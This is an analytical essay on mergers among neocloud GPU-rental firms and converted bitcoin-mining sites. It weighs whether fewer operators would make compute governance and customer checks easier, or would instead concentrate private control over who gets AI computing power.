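# Consolidation among neoclouds and former crypto miners

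## Neoclouds, former bitcoin miners and the kinds of consolidation

Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips over a network. The best known is CoreWeave, which joined the Nasdaq stock exchange in March 2025; others include Nebius, Lambda and Nscale. Neoclouds both compete with and sell to the hyperscalers, the very large general cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Many neoclouds lease the buildings that house their chips, often from companies that built the sites to mine bitcoin, which means running machines around the clock on calculations that earn new bitcoin. Since 2024, neoclouds and former miners have tried to buy one another, signed leases of a decade or more, and accepted guarantees from chipmakers and large technology companies. Governments that want to know who uses large numbers of AI chips, and to regulate that use, have a stake in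 who controls these companies.

### What a neocloud sells

Neoclouds sell time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, plus the networking and storage that let thousands of them work on one job. Some customers rent "bare metal", the machines with no added software, while others also pay for scheduling and monitoring tools. Customers generally sign multi-year "take-or-pay" contracts, which require them to pay for a fixed amount of capacity whether or not they use it, according to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*. CoreWeave's contracts averaged about five years at the end of 2025, and the company borrows against them to build.

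The number of neoclouds depends on the definition. McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* counts more than 100 worldwide, with ten to 15 operating at meaningful scale in the United States. Synergy Research Group's *Neoclouds Currently Growing by Over 200% per Year* ranks OpenAI first, while acknowledging that its business differs from the rest. OpenAI is better known as a buyer of computing, so a count that includes it mixes customers with their suppliers.

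The industry measures capacity in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW) of power rather than in chips, because chips differ between generations and are replaced while the building's power supply stays the same. According to *Building AI data centres at half the cost* (Loizeau, 2026), racks in a conventional data center hall draw 5 to 20 kilowatts each, whereas a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips draws up to 142 and a rack of the next generation should draw 220.

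Power is also scarcer than servers. In *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won’t Survive The AI Boom*, an analysis for the investment firm Contrary, Burch and Margulies (2026) report that new Nvidia servers arrive eight to 16 weeks after an order, while North American utilities quote four to seven years for a grid connection. Sellers of computing capacity even price it by the megawatt. In September 2026 CoreWeave (2026) announced contracts of three to six months at about $40 million per megawatt per year, which is the top of the market. *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the short seller Jim Chanos put the company's revenue across all its running capacity at $9.2 million per megawatt per year. Presumably most of that capacity earns the lower rates of longer, older contracts.

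Companies report power capacity in several ways, so headline megawatt figures need care. Contracted power is what a firm has secured, and active power is what it is running. CoreWeave ran about 70 MW at the end of 2023 and 360 MW a year later. By the end of September 2026 it ran more than 1.7 GW and had contracted for more than 4.6 GW, according to its third-quarter results (CoreWeave 2026). Landlords also distinguish the gross power a site takes from the grid from the "critical IT" power left for computers after cooling and other overheads. In February 2026 the former miner TeraWulf (2026) advertised about 2.9 GW gross across five sites, including two it was still adding. It had leased out 522 MW of critical IT power, and 39 MW was running at its main campus.

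### What the miners had, and what they lacked

Miners chose their sites for cheap and plentiful electricity and cared little about being near customers. So when AI firms came looking for sites, the miners already had industrial land, contracts with utilities, and substations, which step high-voltage power down for local use. "The only place where you can get power and size is the miners," one analyst told Fortune (2025). That was an overstatement even then, but it reflected a common view. Some miners, such as IREN, became neoclouds and bought their own chips, while others, such as Core Scientific, became landlords. CoreWeave also began in crypto mining.

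Little else on a mining site is of much use to an AI tenant. Most mines had no batteries, generators or other backup power, as Smolaks (2025) describes in *Crypto mines are turning into AI factories*, and some kept their machines outdoors with little more than shelter from the rain. Miners could tolerate outages because they lost only the coins they would have earned during them. Many even earned money by switching off when the grid ran short of power.

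*From Bitcoin to AI* (Bajarin, 2025) describes the many changes a bitcoin mine needs before it can house AI equipment. Fans can cool a mining rack, which runs at around ten kilowatts, but above roughly 30 to 40 kilowatts a rack needs liquid piped to the chips. Mines distribute power at 208 to 240 volts and AI equipment takes 480 or more, so the transformers and switchgear must also be replaced. Large substation transformers take two to three years to arrive. Floors may need strengthening, and remote sites often lack fast fiber connections. Bajarin concludes that refitting a mining hall for AI cooling often costs nearly as much as building on empty land.

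Bajarin and Loizeau disagree about how much backup power and fiber a converted site needs. Bajarin expects AI customers to demand availability of at least 99.98 percent, with generators sized at 1.2 to two times the computing load, and thinks poor fiber can make a site unusable. Loizeau sees neoclouds spending much less on both. A training job saves its progress at intervals, so it can resume after an outage and lose perhaps seconds or minutes of computing, and its distance from a city matters little. Much of the disagreement comes from the kind of work each has in mind, since inference, which means running a finished model for users, often can't tolerate interruption or distance. Loizeau expects that growth in time-critical inference would force owners to refit some of the cheaper sites, so a miner that builds only for training risks having a tenant that wants something else in ten years.

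Applied Digital came to Ellendale, North Dakota, for cheap wind power and mined cryptocurrency there on a large scale. It then planned a new 250 MW AI campus at the site for CoreWeave. Smolaks reports that the first building was to have two utility feeds, spare cooling equipment and 360,000 gallons of stored chilled water to keep the chips cool during a power cut.

The economics of converting mining sites to AI depend on which resource is scarce. CoinShares, an asset manager that tracks listed miners, estimates that they earn about $1.5 million in annual profit per megawatt from AI and about $0.5 million from mining, according to The Block's *Bitcoin price recovery unlikely to lure AI-focused miners back, CoinShares says* (2026). Its earlier quarterly report (Butterfill, *CoinShares 2026 Report*, 2026) estimates that a mining site costs $0.7 million to $1 million per megawatt and an AI site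 $8 million to $15 million. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb gives a similar $8 million to $14 million for the shell.

On those numbers, the extra $1 million a year takes eight to 15 years to repay the conversion, before interest. The mining site pays for itself in two years or less, excluding the mining machines. Mining looks better per dollar invested, and AI looks better only per megawatt. A miner should keep mining if it is short of capital, and convert if it can borrow but cannot get more grid power.

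The $1.5 million is probably too high for a pure landlord. Butterfill gives Core Scientific's contract with CoreWeave as $10.2 billion over 12 years, for sites that should reach 590 MW. That is about $1.4 million in revenue per megawatt per year, before costs. The CoinShares figure covers listed miners together, including firms like IREN that rent out chips as well as space. A landlord on Core Scientific's terms would need more than 15 years to recover the cost of the most expensive builds, unless the tenant pays for part of the work. This is why conversions depend on leases of 15 years or more, and on tenants that lenders consider creditworthy.

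At Core Scientific, value has shifted from mining equipment to power and land. In the first quarter of 2026, the company wrote down $266.5 million of mining equipment and infrastructure. In August, according to the newsletter In Bitcoin We Trust (2026), it paid $444.3 million for a company that owned about 40 acres beside its data center in Muskogee, Oklahoma, a substation, and agreements for up to 440 MW. That is roughly $1 million per megawatt for power and land alone, as much as CoinShares estimates it costs to build an entire mine.

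Few of these companies seem likely to return to bitcoin mining. In March Butterfill thought a recovery in bitcoin might lead some operators to reconsider. By September CoinShares considered that unlikely, citing the long leases and the nearly $42 million Core Scientific had paid to cancel an order for new mining machines. Asianet Newsable's *Bitcoin Mining Faces A Shakeout* reports that Core Scientific runs its remaining rigs only to offset the cost of power it has already committed to buy. A few miners, among them Riot and MARA, have kept their options open.

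### One cluster, five companies

In an invented example, a former miner called Millrace owns a site in the American Midwest with a substation and 120 MW of grid power. With efficient liquid cooling, about 100 MW of that is available for the computers. Millrace puts up a suitable building and leases it for 15 years to a neocloud called Kestrel. As landlord, Millrace provides the building, power and cooling for chips that belong to someone else, a service called hosting or colocation.

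Kestrel, the operator, buys GB300 systems from Nvidia, the chip supplier. 100 MW is enough for at most about 700 racks, or 50,000 chips. To pay for them, Kestrel sets up a separate company that holds only the chips and the customer contract, and lenders advance the money to that company. The end customer is Orrery, an AI lab, which signs a five-year take-or-pay contract and trains its models on the cluster.

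This leaves a hole. Kestrel owes Millrace 15 years of rent, and Orrery owes Kestrel five years of fees. The banks that financed Millrace's building have to ask who pays in year six, and Kestrel is a young company with a lot of debt. So they want a guarantor, a large technology company that promises to pay the rent, or to take the space itself, if Kestrel cannot. (TeraWulf's lease to the neocloud Fluidstack, with Google's credit behind it, has this general shape.)

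Kestrel accepts all this because having a site ready a year sooner is worth far more to it than a discount on the lease. At CoreWeave's average revenue, the cluster brings in about $77 million a month, while the rent at Core Scientific's rates is about $12 million.

If Kestrel fails, its lenders can take over the company that holds the chips and collect Orrery's payments, a structure that Burch and Margulies describe as typical of the industry. The guarantor may end up in charge of the building. Orrery's engineers might barely notice, although Orrery chose neither of the firms that would then control the chips and the building.

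### Four kinds of consolidation

Any of these companies could end up with more of the market, and it can happen in several ways that have quite different effects.

In a horizontal merger, Kestrel buys another neocloud, leaving one fewer operator in the market. Burch and Margulies think a wave of such mergers is close to inevitable, because bare-metal computing is much the same from any seller and the leading neoclouds borrow at about 9 percent while newcomers pay 11 percent or more. McKinsey treats consolidation as one of three likely paths, and notes that the larger players acquired or sidelined nearly all the start-ups of the early cloud era, or left them with a niche. But McKinsey's pessimism about neocloud profits rests partly on falling rental prices, and prices rose in 2026. CoreWeave raised its prices by 25 percent in July and by another 10 percent later in the quarter. Weak firms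 have less reason to sell while prices are rising.

In a vertical merger, Kestrel buys Millrace. The number of operators stays the same, but Kestrel no longer has to pay rent or renew a lease, and other neoclouds lose a potential landlord. CoreWeave tried this with Core Scientific, whose shareholders voted the deal down in October 2025.

A company can also buy sites without buying the firm that owns them. Core Scientific's Muskogee deal was legally the purchase of a company, but Core Scientific wanted the substation and the power agreements. TeraWulf has been adding old industrial sites in Kentucky and Maryland for similar reasons. Bankruptcy makes such purchases easier, since a buyer can usually take a failed miner's land and grid connection without its debts. These deals rarely make news, but each one leaves fewer companies in control of scarce power.

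Finally, control can pass through contracts or credit without changing the ownership or number of companies. A lender that can seize Kestrel's chips may attach conditions to the loan. McKinsey notes that chip producers offer neoclouds preferential supply and financing, and sometimes rent capacity back from them. Large neoclouds resell the capacity of small ones under their own name, so a customer deals with one company while another runs the machines. Ordinary bank lending also concentrates the market. Burch and Margulies describe how lenders focus on the finances of a neocloud's customer rather than the neocloud's own, which steers the strongest customers to the largest providers and leaves small operators with the riskier ones.

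Consolidation could help public oversight by creating chokepoints, or hinder it by increasing private control. A chokepoint is a firm or site through which so much computing passes that a rule applied there reaches many users. Private control is a company's power to decide, without public approval, who gets computing, on what terms and for what use. A single merger can increase both, leaving regulators with fewer firms to reach while giving those firms more power.

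Suppose a government orders every operator to report any customer that rents more than 10,000 chips. If Kestrel has merged with a rival, officials have one fewer company to deal with, and a customer that Kestrel turns away has one fewer place to go. If Kestrel has bought Millrace, the number of operators is unchanged. If a lender or guarantor has gained a veto over Kestrel's customers, the order still goes to Kestrel, but a company that the order does not cover decides who may rent the chips.

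## The case that fewer, larger operators are easier to regulate

The idea that consolidation could help regulators comes from work on compute governance, the regulation of AI through the computing power, or "compute", that it needs. The main papers, from 2023 and 2024, focus mostly on chipmakers and hyperscalers. Extending their reasoning to neoclouds is the weakest part of the argument.

### Why chips are easier to govern than code

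*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to regulate than the other inputs to AI models, which are data, algorithms and skilled people, because governments can detect it, withhold it and count it. Training a large model takes thousands of specialized chips in a building that draws a lot of power, and the paper cites an estimate that only around 140 data centers in the 100 MW class existed in 2023. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Chips also have known speeds, so officials can set a numerical limit and check whether a firm has exceeded it.

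Software is much harder to control than chips. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, whereas a chip running one customer's job is unavailable to everyone else.

Concentration in the supply chain makes regulation easier. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for data center GPUs, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made most of the advanced chips, and TSMC depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build. If 50 firms made such chips, a buyer refused by one could try the others.

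Cloud computing was concentrated too. Outside China, a few providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, held most of the data centers that could train large models, and most AI developers rented from them. Because the developers rent, a government that knows who owns the chips still needs the cloud provider to tell it who uses them.

### Cloud firms as intermediaries

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use cloud providers to help regulate AI developers, roughly as they use airlines and banks to help regulate those companies' customers. Airlines check who their passengers are, keep records and refuse boarding to people who break the rules. Cloud providers could similarly verify AI developers, keep records on them and enforce rules, and they could also protect valuable models from theft.

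In the example of Kestrel and Orrery, Kestrel's billing system already holds most of the useful information. Kestrel knows how many chips Orrery rents, for how long, and whether they are networked closely enough to work on one job. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the hours and a typical rate of use gives an estimate of how much computing Orrery has used. Heim and colleagues calculate that reaching the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order, 10<sup>26</sup> operations for one training run, took around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days.

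Kestrel could probably also tell training from inference, because the two leave different traces in power draw and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. The customers in those cases were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against customers who disguise their work.

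Kestrel can't see which data Orrery trains on, or whether Orrery ran a required safety test, without reading Orrery's code and data, which cloud contracts generally forbid. It can close Orrery's account at any time, but it can't pick out and stop one particular model. So a cloud provider could tell officials that a customer is training something very large, and could halt the training, without knowing whether the model is dangerous.

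Sastry and colleagues add that providers should not decide for themselves who gets access, because providers earn money by granting it, and would prefer that regulators set the rules and providers apply them.

The most developed version of the scheme, Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), borrows the checks that banks must run on their clients. Any customer whose total compute use passes a threshold would have to prove who it is and who ultimately owns it. Egan and Heim suggest setting the threshold at about the amount of compute used to train the leading models of 2023. Providers would track each customer's total and raise warnings at, say, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold.

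Egan and Heim expected this to affect only a few customers at a few US providers, which could easily afford it. Heim and colleagues note that far fewer companies can host frontier AI than can run a bank. They add that each host serves several AI developers, so a regulator who supervises one provider learns about many developers.

### From a few clouds to fewer neoclouds

Egan and Heim name Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and Oracle as example providers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a later proposal with similar customer checks, names only Amazon, Microsoft and Google. But McKinsey counts more than 100 neoclouds, so part of the market no longer looks like the one these proposals describe. Mergers among neoclouds would make it more like that market again.

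The regulatory case for neocloud mergers is an inference from the literature. Sastry, Heim, Egan and their colleagues argue that concentration makes governance feasible, not that neocloud mergers are desirable. Heim and colleagues even suggest that antitrust law could help oversight by limiting close partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers, because a provider with a stake in its customer's success has a reason to help that customer file false reports.

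The closest thing to an explicit case for neocloud mergers comes from the industry. In *The Great Neocloud Consolidation Has Already Started*, Cochrane writes that governments don't want to deal with hundreds of providers and are backing "national champion" firms they can trust. Cochrane is chief marketing officer of Vultr, a cloud company that presumably hopes to survive the consolidation, and the passage is about protecting citizens' personal data, not supervising AI training.

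Put as strongly as the literature allows, the argument runs:

1. Each merger of two operators leaves the regulator with one fewer company to instruct, audit and, if necessary, penalize.
2. Much of the cost of supervising a company is the same whatever its size, so the total cost falls as the number of companies falls.
3. A customer that one operator turns away has fewer others to try.
4. Larger operators can afford the compliance staff that small ones lack.

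The cost of supervision matters because the regulators are small. The Trump administration asked for $450 million for fiscal year 2027 for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency in charge of export controls. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, think even that would not close the gap between the agency's duties and its resources. They conclude that the workable verification methods are those that rely on private firms for much of the checking.

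That division of labor can be very lopsided in banking. Egan and Heim put the 2024 budget of the US Treasury unit that polices money laundering at $229 million, with funding for 350 staff, while US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance in 2022. A rule like this is cheap for the government and expensive for firms, and the expense is hardest on the smallest firms.

Mergers reduce a regulator's work by less than they reduce the number of companies, though. After two neoclouds merge, officials would have one set of customer records and one compliance department to review, but just as many data centers to visit. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective but labor-intensive, so a small agency would probably struggle most with the visits.

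I find the claim about compliance staff only partly convincing.

Small neoclouds seem to be short of such staff. Cochrane writes that "fly-by-night" ones often lack the people to meet strict standards. In a forum comment, which is weak evidence by itself, Hillier cites the research firm SemiAnalysis on the many small neoclouds that lack basic security certifications. But size doesn't make a firm comply. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks reported much. Reporting rose sharply only after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. Established companies may also cheat. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, a major server maker, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald write that the alleged scheme involved showing inspectors dummy servers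 with fake serial-number stickers.

### Ten providers, one of which does not check

Refusing a customer may achieve little if another provider will accept it. Suppose ten neoclouds rent out chips, and nine check their customers carefully while the tenth checks nobody. A front company for a sanctioned buyer asks all ten. The nine refusals delay it by a few days, and then it rents from the tenth. Against a customer this persistent, nine careful firms offer barely more protection than none. Ansari similarly argues that real customer checks are straightforward for a single provider but hard to coordinate across several, because a customer refused by one can spread its work over others.

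If the ten firms merge at random, two at a time, the gap may or may not close, depending on which firm's habits each merged firm keeps. The table shows the chance that a firm with Tern's habits is still in business.

| Operators left | If a merged firm always keeps the checks | If the buyer's habits win, and either firm is equally likely to be the buyer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 22% | 50% |
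| 3 | 7% | 30% |
| 2 | 2% | 20% |

Halving the number of firms closes the gap about four times in five if the checks always survive, but only half the time if the merged firm keeps the buyer's habits. When Tern's habits survive until three firms are left, they apply to a third of the market on average, up from a tenth, which gives the front company a much larger cluster to rent. Real mergers are not random, and a careless small firm is more likely to be bought than to buy, so the truth is probably nearer the middle column. The gap also reopens if one careless new firm enters the market.

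Customers can also split their work among operators. If warnings are set at 50 percent of the threshold, a customer that buys 49 percent from each of ten operators gets 4.9 times the threshold without triggering any. With three operators it can get 1.47 times the threshold, and with two it stays just below. Splitting has practical limits, because a large training run needs its chips close together on a fast network. But a developer can train for a few weeks with one provider and then move the partly trained model to the next, which is why Heim and colleagues want providers to track how fast a customer is computing as well as its running total.

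However many operators there are, they could catch a customer who splits work among them if they compared records. Egan and Heim worry that US antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors. They see some hope in an earlier government statement that sharing information on cyber threats is unlikely to break the law, and in cryptographic methods that let firms find the customers they have in common without revealing their other customers. Three years later, Avellar and Grunewald were still proposing a sharing platform, modeled on the ones banks use against fraud.

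A merger avoids the antitrust problem, since one company can compare its own records freely. That may be the best argument for consolidation in this area, but it is an odd one, because a competition authority that allowed two rivals to merge would be permitting far more than a shared list of suspicious customers. A legal duty on all ten firms to run checks and pool their warnings would deal with Tern and the splitter without any mergers, though the duty would be cheaper to enforce with fewer firms.

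### What has to be true

The argument depends on mergers removing operators faster than new ones appear, which is an empirical question. It also depends on the merged firm knowing what is going on in its data centers. When a hyperscaler rents a neocloud's cluster and lets its own customers use it, the neocloud's records show only the hyperscaler. Egan and Heim propose that providers look into such subletting where relevant, but a large neocloud can see no more of a reseller's customers than a small one can.

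Another difficulty, raised in work from 2025 and 2026, is that monitoring training alone is no longer enough, because developers increasingly improve results by using more compute for inference. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) proposes that cloud providers also report unusually large inference jobs, but concedes that this would be more intrusive, since providers would have to learn something about what the compute was for. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) doubts that dangerous uses would be large enough for a provider to notice, and notes objections that customer checks conflict with privacy rules.

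Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to regulate. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes from the literature that oversight through cloud firms is necessary but insufficient, because people can run such models in far more places than a few large clouds. Even merging the neoclouds into a single giant would not change that. Sastry and colleagues had already warned that a given level of ability takes less compute every year, and that developers may learn to train across scattered sites. They expected the most capable models to keep needing very large clusters, so the case for a few well-supervised operators is strongest for the biggest training runs. Small neoclouds could never have hosted those runs, so mergers among them do little to make the runs easier to regulate.

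Finally, a regulator needs legal authority to act. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the US executive order that Heim and colleagues had built on. The wider cloud market is also a discouraging precedent, because having few large companies hasn't led to regulation there. *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives Amazon, Microsoft and Google a combined 62 percent of cloud revenue, compares that concentration to banking and air travel, and observes that policymakers have still failed to regulate the industry.

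Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a rule BIS issued in November 2026. It requires a license when suppliers know their chips will give companies in China or certain other countries remote access to large amounts of computing. Sellers of Nvidia chips soon warned neoclouds that they could lose their supply if they rented even part of their capacity to Chinese firms, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia Chip Sellers Warn Neoclouds Against Serving Chinese Firms*, which relays a CNBC report.

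That warning would be about as effective with 20 neoclouds as with 200, because all of them need chips. The chip supply is therefore already a chokepoint for enforcing a rule about who may rent, and neocloud mergers add little to it. But chip sellers don't see what customers run on installed machines, so enforcing a rule about large training runs would still depend on the operators and how many there are.

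## The case that consolidation strengthens private control

The company that runs a chip can cut off whoever is using it. Sastry and colleagues cite this as a reason governments can regulate compute, but the company has this power even without government direction. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of shared ownership in AI, argues that a resource this easy to meter and withhold tends to end up under private control. Shared pools exist only where people deliberately build and defend them.

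The fullest case against leaving this power with a few firms is *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024). They use "antimonopoly" for any policy, including antitrust law, that deals with the economic, social or political harm that dominant firms do. They write mostly about chipmakers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and hardly mention neoclouds, so applying their argument to neocloud mergers takes an inference, just as the case for consolidation did. If the argument does apply, mergers leave customers with fewer alternatives and give the surviving firms more freedom to choose among customers, more protection from punishment and more say over the rules.

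### Fewer places to go

Narechania and Sitaraman attribute concentration in the cloud market largely to its costs. Data centers are so expensive that few firms can enter the market, and *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) adds that such costs favor firms able to reserve scarce capacity years in advance. Existing customers also find it hard to leave because they must rework their software, hire people who know the new system and often pay a fee to take their data out. Some businesses have said they would not switch even for a 20 percent discount.

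These costs are probably lower at neoclouds, because bare-metal machines are much the same everywhere. Take-or-pay contracts bind neocloud customers instead, so alternatives matter most when they sign.

Suppose Orrery, the AI lab from the earlier example, needs 100 MW at one site by spring. Each of six neoclouds has a one-in-three chance of having a block that size free. Mergers pool capacity, so a merged firm can make an offer whenever any of the original firms could have.

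| Neoclouds left | No offer | One offer | Two or more offers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 9% | 26% | 65% |
| 3 | 9% | 33% | 58% |
| 2 | 9% | 42% | 50% |
| 1 | 9% | 91% | 0% |

The mergers don't make Orrery more likely to go without compute. They gradually reduce its chance of getting a second offer, which it could use to bargain over the first, until the last merger eliminates that chance. In a shortage, mergers matter even less. If each of the six firms has only a one-in-ten chance of having free space, Orrery gets two or more offers 11 percent of the time, and 9 percent after mergers reduce the six firms to three.

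Vipra and Myers West (2023), in *Computational Power and AI*, also attribute much of the market power of chipmakers and cloud firms to scarcity. Their report is for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. CoreWeave's price rises in 2026 fit this explanation, since the market still had many sellers at the time. The harm from mergers would presumably appear later, once supply caught up with demand and customers had reason to expect lower prices.

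Some researchers doubt that the cloud market is very concentrated. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, gives cloud infrastructure a score of 1,410 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all firms' market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares, so a merger between neoclouds with 3 and 2 percent of the cloud market would add 12 points.

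Ramzanali (2025), in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, finds similar market shares more worrying. The three hyperscalers' combined share is nearly double the 35 percent held by the three largest US banks and slightly above the 63 percent held by the three largest airlines. Neither comparison helps Orrery much. Many firms in the cloud market could never supply 100 MW of GPUs in one place, so the market that matters to a large AI developer has far fewer sellers than the index assumes. Nobody seems to have calculated an index for that narrower market.

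### Could a merged neocloud rival the hyperscalers?

Supporters of mergers can reply that the dangerous concentration is among the largest tech companies. The Daily Upside's *Neocloud Competition Heats Up As Nebius’ Market Value Rivals Coreweave’s* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute in April 2026, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A merged neocloud that could borrow more cheaply and build faster might give customers a serious alternative to those five.

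Neoclouds seem to put pressure on hyperscalers' prices. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, found that the same type of Nvidia server cost an average of $98 an hour at a hyperscaler and $34 at a neocloud, according to Journal du Net's *Les néoclouds sont-ils déjà condamnés ?*. TBR's *5 Ways Neocloud Will Disrupt the Original Cloud Disruptors* estimates that CoreWeave takes $2.6 billion to $3.2 billion of business from the hyperscalers, and expects the hyperscalers to lose more by cutting prices in response. These figures describe a market with many separate neoclouds, so they support keeping neoclouds in business but are only weak evidence for merging them.

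Neoclouds also supply the companies they are supposed to rival. Vipra and Myers West describe a Microsoft contract, potentially worth billions of dollars, for access to CoreWeave's GPUs. If a merged neocloud rented most of its chips to Microsoft, it would add to Microsoft's capacity and leave fewer chips for smaller labs looking for an alternative.

The case for a merger is stronger when one of the firms would otherwise fail. In October 2026 the research firm Gartner said that 80 percent of neoclouds could stop operating independently by 2032, according to CNA's *Musk's warning hits neocloud stocks as debt concerns mount*. If a failing neocloud's data centers would otherwise go to a hyperscaler, selling them to another neocloud leaves customers better off. If another neocloud would have bought them out of bankruptcy anyway, the merger mainly saves time.

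### Choosing who gets compute

A seller with few rivals can also refuse customers, or serve some before others. Narechania and Sitaraman give the example of the chipmaker TSMC, which put Apple ahead of other customers during a shortage. At a conference covered in LeMagIT's *Compétition et IA*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, said cloud providers can pick the "champions" of AI by deciding who gets computing power.

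Sellers that act against their customers usually do so because they have a competing product. Microsoft, which sells search data to smaller search engines, threatened to cut off rivals that used the data to train their own AI models. Amazon's cloud customers have complained that Amazon copied their products. Vipra and Myers West found that some startups chose Oracle's cloud partly because Oracle did not compete with them.

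Most neoclouds rent out chips and have no leading AI model of their own. If Kestrel, the neocloud in the earlier example, bought a similar firm, it would gain more power to turn Orrery away but no new reason to do so. A neocloud partly owned by an AI developer would have such a reason. In 2026, Google, which makes its own models, announced a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone to sell compute. Minority shareholders can also have influence. Sharma (2026) writes in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* that executives at Microsoft, a minority investor in OpenAI, weighed in on who should sit on OpenAI's board during its 2023 leadership crisis.

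*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a much larger abuse of power, in which a small group seizes control of a state. Anyone attempting this today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. Advanced AI could do much of their work, so a small group with exclusive access to the strongest systems might not need them. The paper is mainly about AI developers and governments, but the group would also need somewhere to run the systems, and independent operators could refuse to host them. Each merger leaves one fewer operator who could refuse. Their ability to refuse is a weak safeguard, though, because operators generally can't see what their customers are running.

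Keeping many small neoclouds would not end favoritism, because one supplier can favor some of them over others. Vipra and Myers West write that in 2023 Nvidia gave CoreWeave and Lambda priority over the largest cloud companies for its H100 chips. Nvidia wanted more competition among its customers, partly because the big clouds were designing their own chips. It also invested $100 million in CoreWeave, which then borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips. Nvidia therefore helped the neoclouds become independent of the hyperscalers, but they came to depend on Nvidia instead. A larger neocloud might get better terms from Nvidia than ten small ones could, which is perhaps the best reason to think that a merger could reduce private control overall.

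### Penalties that hurt the customers

Narechania and Sitaraman call the owners of cloud infrastructure "mission-critical providers of national infrastructure" for the US government and military. Ramzanali notes that cloud outages have grounded flights and halted government services. A regulator that suspended a provider would cause the same kind of outage.

Suppose Kestrel ignores an order to report its largest customers. If it runs a single 100 MW cluster, officials can suspend it, and Orrery is the main innocent victim. If it has grown through mergers to 3 GW and serves 30 labs and a defense ministry, a suspension would do more damage than the missing reports, and Kestrel's managers know that. Officials would probably fine it or negotiate instead.

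AI's weight in the economy may add to their reluctance. In a later essay, Ramzanali (2025) cites estimates that investment in AI data centers and computing infrastructure supported 92 percent of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. Sharma warns that because AI companies own stakes in one another, the failure of one could spread to the rest. Sharma also objects to proposals for the US government to take stakes in leading AI companies, because a government that owned shares in a firm would lose money by punishing it. The AI Now Institute, however, calls the idea that these companies are "too big to fail" a myth.

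No neocloud seems to be in that position yet. CNA reports that bonds of CoreWeave and Nebius hit record lows in October 2026, which would be unlikely if lenders expected a government rescue. But debt can protect a firm from punishment in another way. CoreWeave lost $740 million in the first quarter of 2026, and a fine large enough to hurt such a company might push it into default, which would threaten its customers' service just as a suspension would.

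Size does make a firm easier to watch. CoreWeave is listed and must publish accounts, so outsiders know a good deal about its power, prices and contracts, while a private neocloud with 20 MW can disclose almost nothing. But the AI Now Institute's toolkit on data center policy notes that large technology firms build data centers through special-purpose companies, whose debts do not appear on the parent's balance sheet. It recommends that policymakers ban the practice for public firms or investigate the deals fully. Better disclosure would help officials find out that Kestrel had broken a rule, but it would not make them more willing to switch off 30 labs.

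### Influence over the rules

Narechania and Sitaraman argue that economic power also becomes political power, citing findings by political scientists that companies and trade associations have an outsized influence on policy. Delay makes this worse because regulators know too little about a new technology to write good rules, and by the time they know enough, its makers are strong enough to weaken or block those rules. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, similarly warns that waiting too long would let the large incumbents extend their market power.

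Large neoclouds could have a reason to support customer checks of the kind Egan and Heim propose. If such checks cost every operator $5 million a year, a neocloud with 10 MW that earned as much per megawatt as CoreWeave would spend over 5 percent of its revenue on them, while one with 1,000 MW would spend about 0.05 percent. The large firm could afford strict checks, and might gain from them if they pushed small rivals to sell their businesses. So a rule that is easier to enforce in a consolidated market could itself cause consolidation. Exempting small firms would avoid this, but sanctioned buyers could then turn to the exempt firms.

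Small firms lobby through trade associations, so breaking up the industry would not end lobbying. A strong neocloud might also push for rules that the hyperscalers dislike, such as limits on the fees for moving data out. The lobbying argument is the most speculative part of the case, because its evidence comes from other industries and from companies far larger than any neocloud.

### Separation, equal access and public compute

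The remedies that these writers propose were mostly designed with the hyperscalers in mind, and some would do nothing about a neocloud merger.

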